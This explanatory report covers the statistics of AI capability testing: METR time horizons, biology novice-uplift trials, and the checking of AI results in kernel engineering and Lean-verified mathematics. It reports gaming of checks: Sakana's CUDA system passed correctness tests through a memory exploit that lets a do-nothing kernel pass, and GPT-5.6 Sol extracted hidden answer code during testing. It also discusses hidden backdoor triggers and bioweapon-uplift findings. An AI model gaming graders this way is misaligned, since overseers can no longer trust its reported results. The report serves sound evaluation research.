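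If the two rates are 1% and 0.1%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower by about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The tester can stop and accept the lower rate after 326 failures in a row, but an early success adds about 254 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

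If the lower rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the tester needs 585 failures in a row instead of 326, because the two rates are harder to tell apart. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on testing driver-assistance systems and automated cars, criticises one proposed way of choosing this rate as arbitrary, even though the choice strongly affects how much testing is needed.

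Testing many capabilities requires a stricter standard for each test. Suppose a model's rate is exactly at the threshold for each of 20 capabilities. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of error, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will wrongly pass the model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then needs 597 attempts without a success instead of 299. One success in 520, with its probability of 3.4%, would not be enough if the tester had examined even two capabilities, because the limit for each would be 2.5%.

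Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities rested on tests with too little statistical power. These tests had little chance of justifying their conclusion even if it was true. For example, 50 failures in 50 attempts are consistent with any success rate up to 5.8%, so a tester who made only 50 attempts could not have shown that the rate was below 1%.

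Even 299 attempts may be too few to confirm that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance of seeing no harmful outputs, so the test would usually be inconclusive. An inconclusive result would not show that the model is dangerous.

### Repeating the prompt that worked

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That is reasonable when a tester sends the same prompt 520 times, but less so for 520 different prompts. Every prompt could work 0.19% of the time, or one prompt could work every time and the other 519 never. The average rate is the same, but the second case is far more useful to an attacker.

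A tester can distinguish these cases by sending the successful prompt another 20 times. If its success rate is 0.19%, there is less than a 4% chance of another harmful output, whereas a prompt that always works will produce 20. This takes far fewer prompts than the original test, and if the concern is misuse, the result matters more than a precise average.

Published reports sometimes leave out the numbers needed for this. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, except that about half were for one of the four prompts. Readers therefore can't work out how often a response was harmful, even though users receive individual responses.

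Similar prompts also provide less evidence than unrelated ones. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results in each group. By a standard approximation, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts (520/1.9). With groups of 25, the figure falls to 153.

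Kaur adds that any bound applies only to the kind of prompts tested. A model that is harmless on almost every prompt in a test set could still be harmful on almost every prompt that people send. She compared two test sets with real conversations and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real prompts. But the real prompts came mostly from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

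### "Always adds correctly"

Some claims of ability are universal. "This model always adds correctly" is a claim about every pair of numbers, so one wrong sum refutes it, while a million correct sums do not prove it. This is the reverse of the usual situation in AI testing, where a single success is decisive and a single failure proves almost nothing.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines mathematically when a limited number of tests can establish a capability. If the capability is average performance on tasks drawn at random from a known source, sampling can measure it for any model, regardless of the model's internal workings. For a success rate near 50%, about 9,600 random tasks are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

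Testing under several sets of conditions can take many more samples. Wu and colleagues prove that testing 100 unrelated environments, each with its own kind of task, may take about 100 times as many samples as testing one. If the environments overlap, the same samples can help with several of them, and the tester may need far fewer. Without such overlap, finding only the environment where the model fails most often is no easier than measuring all of them. This is a problem for anyone testing for misuse, since attackers look for the conditions that suit them best.

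Sampling cannot in general establish that a model is correct on every task. Wu and colleagues prove this for small logical circuits, which take a string of n bits and, in this proof, output 1 for a task the model gets wrong. The proof compares two possibilities:

1. The model makes no mistakes.
2. The model is wrong on a single block of W consecutive inputs, at a random position, and right everywhere else.

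A tester who tries T inputs has at most a T × W/2^n chance of hitting the block. If that chance is at most 1/4, at least three times in four the tester sees only correct answers in both cases and cannot tell the cases apart.

Two numbers below about 4.3 billion take up 64 bits together, so there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible additions of two such numbers. If a model gets 2,001 consecutive additions wrong, a billion random tests have only about a one in nine million chance of finding any of the errors.

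Ruling out a look-up table does not remove this doubt, because a model can calculate its answers and still go wrong in a small hidden region of inputs. Such a model need not be much more complicated than a correct one, because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the region.

The proof relies on the possibility that errors are confined to a small region of inputs, which is impossible for some models. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. A parity function that uses the wrong bits gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the mistake only about once in a thousand times. Nobody has shown that language models have a structure that makes errors similarly easy to detect, and Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to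 language models.

A few errors don't matter for most purposes. If a model gets a million random sums right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about three in a million. That is low enough for almost anyone who needs a calculator, but not for someone who believes the model has a deliberately hidden trigger, because whoever planted the trigger will not choose an input at random.

### When a low rate is enough

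A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts sounds incapable, and by Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliability it is. But someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. In the example with 520 prompts, an attacker would need about 93 attempts for a 63% chance of a harmful output if the true success rate is at the top of the exact interval, and about 20,500 if it is at the bottom.

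The successful answer helps only someone who can recognise it. If the task is to write code that exploits a flaw in a program, the attacker can run every answer on a private copy of the program and keep the one that works. If an expert has to spend ten minutes checking each answer, 1,000 answers take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The expert might do the task faster without the model.

A slightly unreliable check can make a low success rate almost useless. Suppose a novice's check always accepts a good answer but also wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones. If about one in 1,000 answers is good, the novice will accept that one and about ten bad ones, with no way to tell them apart. If acting on a bad answer is expensive or dangerous, the novice has gained little.

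Repeated attempts also help less when a model fails the same tasks every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% success rate on each task, ten attempts would almost certainly solve any given one. With the pattern METR found, ten attempts would solve only about two thirds of the tasks.

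However, "always" may be too strong. METR usually runs each task six times, and six failures out of six are consistent with a success rate as high as 39%.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR's time horizons show how much the answer to whether a model can do something can depend on the reliability required. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both lengths are in human time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

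METR's estimates for three recent Anthropic models are:

| Model | 50% horizon, in hours | 80% horizon, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | probably 16 or more | 3.1 |

On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 would succeed about two times in three at a programming task that takes an expert four hours. It can therefore do such tasks if we require 50% reliability, but not if we require 80%. Lowering the requirement from 80% to 50% makes its time horizon, the length of task it can do at the required reliability, ten times longer. One success at a 12-hour task would refute the claim that the model never completes such tasks, but it wouldn't settle whether the model can do four-hour ones.

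An attacker who can check results and try again may be satisfied with a success rate far below 50%. A company that leaves a model to work unsupervised may want 99%, but METR does not report a horizon at that level. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because if 2% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model can't reach 99%. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is not a reliable estimate.

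The published horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, and it had to estimate how long many of them would take a human. The best models could already do most of the tasks in the set, which made it hard to tell strong models apart. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

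*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model can do a task of a particular length.

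Equal ratios on this scale do not always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

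METR (2026) estimates a 50% horizon of a little over 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, but this estimate also depends on what counts as success. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate changes greatly with how the testers detect and treat such runs.

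The kind of work may matter even more than the required reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At the same 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, so the required reliability can't explain the gap. Naam attributes it to real work being much messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and results a program can check. But extrapolation error may account for some of the gap, because the horizons weren't measured directly on these models.

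*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful. They still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A success rate for such work depends on where the researchers set the bar, and a slightly higher bar could turn most of the borderline successes into failures.

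## AI help for novices in biology: success compared with a control group

A success rate measures how often a model completes a task, but a warning about dangerous help is about what people can do with the model. The usual fear is that someone with no training in biology could use a model to make a dangerous virus. This is a comparative claim, because a model helps only if people do better with it than without it. If a model correctly answers a hard question about viruses, that refutes the claim that it knows nothing about them, but not the claim that it offers nothing beyond a search engine, which might have found the same answer in a minute. Anthropic therefore holds that tests should compare a model's usefulness with that of the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

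### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give only one group the AI, and compare the groups' success rates. They can report the result as a difference or a ratio.

Suppose 100 people try to repair a radio using the internet, and 50 succeed. Another 100 try with the internet and an AI model, and 60 succeed. The AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

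Now suppose the repair is much harder, and only 1 person in 100 succeeds with the internet, compared with 3 in 100 with the AI. The AI triples the success rate, though the difference is only two percentage points. That difference hardly matters for radios, but if each success could start an epidemic, two more successes per 100 attempts would be terrible.

A novice who succeeds with a model's help might have succeeded anyway, and researchers can't watch the same person make the same first attempt with and without AI. A single success therefore can't refute the claim that AI adds nothing. Refuting it requires a difference between groups that is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, since random assignment may put the more skilful people in one group.

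### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer identifies all the true ones. Someone who guessed whether each statement was true would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a ten-statement question right.

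Expert virologists averaged 22.2% on a test that gave them 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them consult anything except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions from their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts.

Models have continued to improve on written tests. The AI Security Institute found that models first matched experts on its own open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models that four developers released over 41 months and found that hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology increased within every developer's series.

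These results refute the claim that models lack expert knowledge of virology. They can't establish uplift, which is the difference between how well a novice does with the model and without it, because they compare a model with an expert. The AI Security Institute says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to support laboratory work as well as a researcher with a PhD does.

Some newer tests come closer to that work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), models in a scaffold did tasks that required both biology and programming, and the leading ones matched or beat human experts. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. This refutes the claim that a model's instructions never work on real equipment, but the robot test had no control group.

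Models did less well at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, so an equally sensible alternative could lose marks. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints led the models to use knowledge they had failed to apply. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice probably wouldn't know what to say.

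### Novices on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices' work with and without AI help, a comparison that the expert tests leave out. They gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks from eight test sets, to do on paper or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models from mid-2025. Ten of them answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had programming experience, did the coding tasks under one condition each.

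AI raised the novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) instead of the success rates. The two measures are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes common. For example, going from 50% to 80% multiplies the success rate by 1.6 but the odds by 4.

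On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. This is strong evidence against the claim that models add nothing beyond what a search engine provides on such questions.

AI gave no benefit on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper the exercise was based on, which left much less for a model to find or explain. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

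Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, and novices with access to models scored 25.3%. The novices could have doubled their score by copying a good model's answers. Many of them tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when the models disagreed. A model's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help an untrained user, even on tasks done outside a laboratory.

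### The laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Earlier trials had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers.

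Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and nobody taught them laboratory techniques. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

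The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The four successes with AI prove that a novice with a model's help can complete the core tasks. They are not evidence of uplift on their own, because five people completed the tasks without AI. If the researchers had run only the AI group, the result might have looked alarming.

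### What nine successes can refute

A METR researcher helped run the trial, and METR says the result surprised most experts. Hong and colleagues had planned for a large effect, and experts and skilled forecasters in a separate survey had also predicted one.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.15 |
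| Survey of forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The trial refuted these predictions if we measure uplift as the difference between the two groups' success rates, but not if we measure it as the ratio. By a standard method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group, which excludes both predicted differences. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so it includes both predicted ratios. The trial is good evidence that these models did not enable an extra 15 novices in every 100 to complete the core tasks, but it does not rule out that they doubled a very small success rate.

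Nine successes are too few to settle whether AI helped. The split of four successes with AI and five without would be about 2.4 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds of success. This likelihood ratio only weakly favours no difference. Four more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio of success rates from 0.79 to 1.58.

Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. They had expected about 75 people per group to be plenty, but the tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

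The other results mostly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

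In a model that combined all the tasks, the estimated success with AI was typically about 1.4 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the results came in, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Still, the estimate fits the other results better than "no uplift" does. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the pattern a positive trend but notes that it is not statistically significant.

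An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If AI helped five people who would have failed and misled five who would have succeeded, the two groups would do equally well. That matters for misuse, since the people who benefit most from a model may be the most dangerous. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences and found none, but they could test only the cell-growing task because too few people completed the harder ones.

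### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually learn by watching and doing. A novice who has read a model's description of a healthy dish of cells still has to recognise one. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the work being done.

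But more than half of the trial's internet group succeeded at growing cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge makes the task difficult. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is unwise. The trial's results support their view for growing cells but not for the other core tasks, which most people in both groups failed.

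A different explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on DNA assembly, for which participants first had to choose the right materials from a list. This choice takes no manual skill, and a model with enough information should be able to make it.

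In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 succeeded, which made it seem that the other 44 had failed at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempts. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the practical step from 12/56 (21%) to 12/29 (41%).

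The 41% may make the practical step look easier than it is, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis shows that a large share of the failures began with a wrong decision that better advice could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They infer that a new trial might find more uplift, which is reasonable, though the models' answers alone can't show how much more.

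### Why other studies found uplift

The AI Security Institute found a much larger effect than the trial did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The Institute checked in a laboratory that such plans could work. However, the participants did not have to carry out their plans.

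The Institute also says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. As worded, this is a claim about success, not uplift. It would also be true of the Active Site trial, even though novices without a model succeeded slightly more often in that trial.

Developers' own trials have mostly tested planning as well. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes Anthropic trials in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people can noticeably change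 the average. The Institute listed no comparable trial from any of the six other developers it reviewed in July 2025.

The task seems to explain most of the disagreement between Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI helped a lot, and Hong and colleagues, who found that it helped little. Zhang's participants had to give correct written answers, whereas Hong's had to produce living cells and usable DNA in a laboratory. Both studies tested novices with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards are an unlikely explanation, because the laboratory group's models had no filters, and about 90% of the people using AI on the written tasks gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

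Users' skill probably matters too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The Active Site trial could hardly test this, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A small effect among novices therefore does not show that a trained biologist would gain little. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though it expects these trials to be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

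A null result from 2025 also cannot refute a claim about the models of late 2026, because the models keep changing. Four new leading models appeared during the trial, and participants received GPT-5 only about two weeks before it ended. METR recommends new trials about twice a year and says cost is not the main obstacle, since this one cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading written biology benchmark.

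METR also cautions that a trial may underestimate what a model can do for determined users. Participants had only a short course in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and combine the steps, and the trial did not test whether AI would help with that.

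### What "without AI" means

Any measurement of uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. In 2025, both teams had to keep their control groups away from the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Comparing AI with the internet alone still helps estimate how much AI has added in total. But people can now use both, and if a new model refuses to help someone, they can ask another model.

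A developer deciding whether to release a model may therefore want to know what it adds to the models already available. Such a comparison can make a steady increase in danger look harmless. If each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by a fifth compared with the model before it, developers could truthfully report a small uplift for each one, even though together the five models multiply the rate by 1.2^5, or about 2.5.

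Even if AI greatly increases novices' success in the laboratory, the risk of an outbreak may not rise by the same factor, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid discovery. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

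## Withdrawn results and computer-checked proofs: whether the success was real

In the Active Site trial, staff judged each sample without knowing whether its maker had used AI, so there is little reason to doubt the nine successes. Announcements by AI companies don't always rest on such careful grading. In 2025, Sakana AI reported speed-ups that came partly from a faulty test, and OpenAI staff said GPT-5 had solved problems whose solutions had already been published. In late 2026, by contrast, AI models helped settle two famous mathematical questions with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

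### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. AI models repeat these operations so often that a faster kernel can save a lot of money. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2025), Sakana said its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models. The system sped up 186 of 250 tasks, but by a median factor of only 1.52.

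An evaluation program checked each kernel for correctness and timed it. A reader who posts online as main_horse tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had cheated. In an update reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked this reader and wrote that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* adds that outside analysts could not confirm the claimed speed-ups.

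Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford team behind the test tasks, describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass such a check. It works roughly like this:

1. The evaluation program runs the trusted PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory.
2. The new kernel requests memory for its own answer and gets the same stretch.
3. The kernel stops without writing anything.
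4. The evaluation program reads that stretch of memory, finds the right answer and passes the kernel.

A kernel that does nothing runs extremely fast. The result relied on the auxiliary assumption that the grader compared the right answer with something the kernel had computed, and that assumption was false.

A small flaw in a grader becomes serious when a system makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one kernel in 10,000 really is 100 times faster, while one in 1,000 exploits the flaw and only looks that fast. Then ten of every eleven kernels that seem 100 times faster will be fakes. If the system also builds new kernels from its fastest ones, it will spread the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analysed thousands of runs by three leading models, treats this as a central failure of systems that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a score. It proposes measuring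 the problem by also scoring the code on a separate set of tasks. Testers can also check whether a speed-up is physically possible, since no kernel can finish before the chip has had time to read the data.

The correction removed a false counterexample to the claim that Sakana's system could not write fast kernels, which left that claim as untested as before. But the episode refuted a different universal claim, that the system never exploits flaws in its tests.

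### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

OpenAI's mistake in October 2025 was to describe existing solutions as new, not to give wrong answers. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists which of them are open. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", because it had found a twenty-year-old solution to problem 339. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how this modest claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke reported similar results for ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

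Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, as The Decoder reported. Weil deleted his post.

The auxiliary assumption that any problem the site listed as open was unsolved turned out to be false. The person who kept the list recognised the error from reading the post, without rerunning anything. GPT-5 really did succeed, but at searching. Its success refutes the claim that a model can't find a relevant paper that a specialist has missed, but is no evidence that GPT-5 could solve a problem nobody had solved.

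No search of the literature can prove that an AI's solution is new, because "no earlier paper contains this solution" is a universal claim. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. The other 18 may be new, or they may be in earlier papers that nobody has found yet. There is much less doubt about a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, because number theorists would have known if somebody had proved it twenty years ago.

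### What Lean checks

Mathematicians normally check each other's proofs, which can take a long time. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). AI models can now write proofs much faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers and soon withdrew three because of a sign error.

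None of those three came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in a form a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A proof the kernel accepts is as good as a careful expert's, even if a model found it by guessing and failed a thousand times first.

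Lean provides a much stronger check than Sakana's evaluation program, which looked at a kernel's output on particular inputs. Lean checks an argument that covers every case, so it can establish that a method always adds correctly, which no number of correct sums can do.

The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that covered all natural numbers would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

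This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would reveal the mistake. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone wrote "n is at least 3 and at most 2", no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a statement that looks like Fermat's theorem.

Buzzard notes that people may have to read thousands of lines of definitions to understand what a formal theorem means. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that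 the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean code, carries a notice that people still need to verify whether its formal statements are faithful to the originals.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is a universal claim, like "all swans are white", but unlike a claim about swans, a claim of this kind can be proved, because mathematicians can reason from axioms about every case at once.

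On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Volunteers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's standard library of mathematics). They used four questions that Buzzard had posted eight days earlier.

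| Question | How they answered it for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the theorem says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
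| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Only the first question requires human judgement, and the timing helps answer it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

The other questions matter because Lean code can pass the checker without proving the theorem. For example, it could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Someone could also have tampered with Mathlib, the library that defines the zeta function. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann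 Hypothesis* that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

The kernel itself could have a flaw, and earlier in 2026 Lean's developers reported one that could have let a false proof through. The independent checkers guard against this because different people wrote them in different programming languages. Two of them also come with formal proofs, assuming only standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

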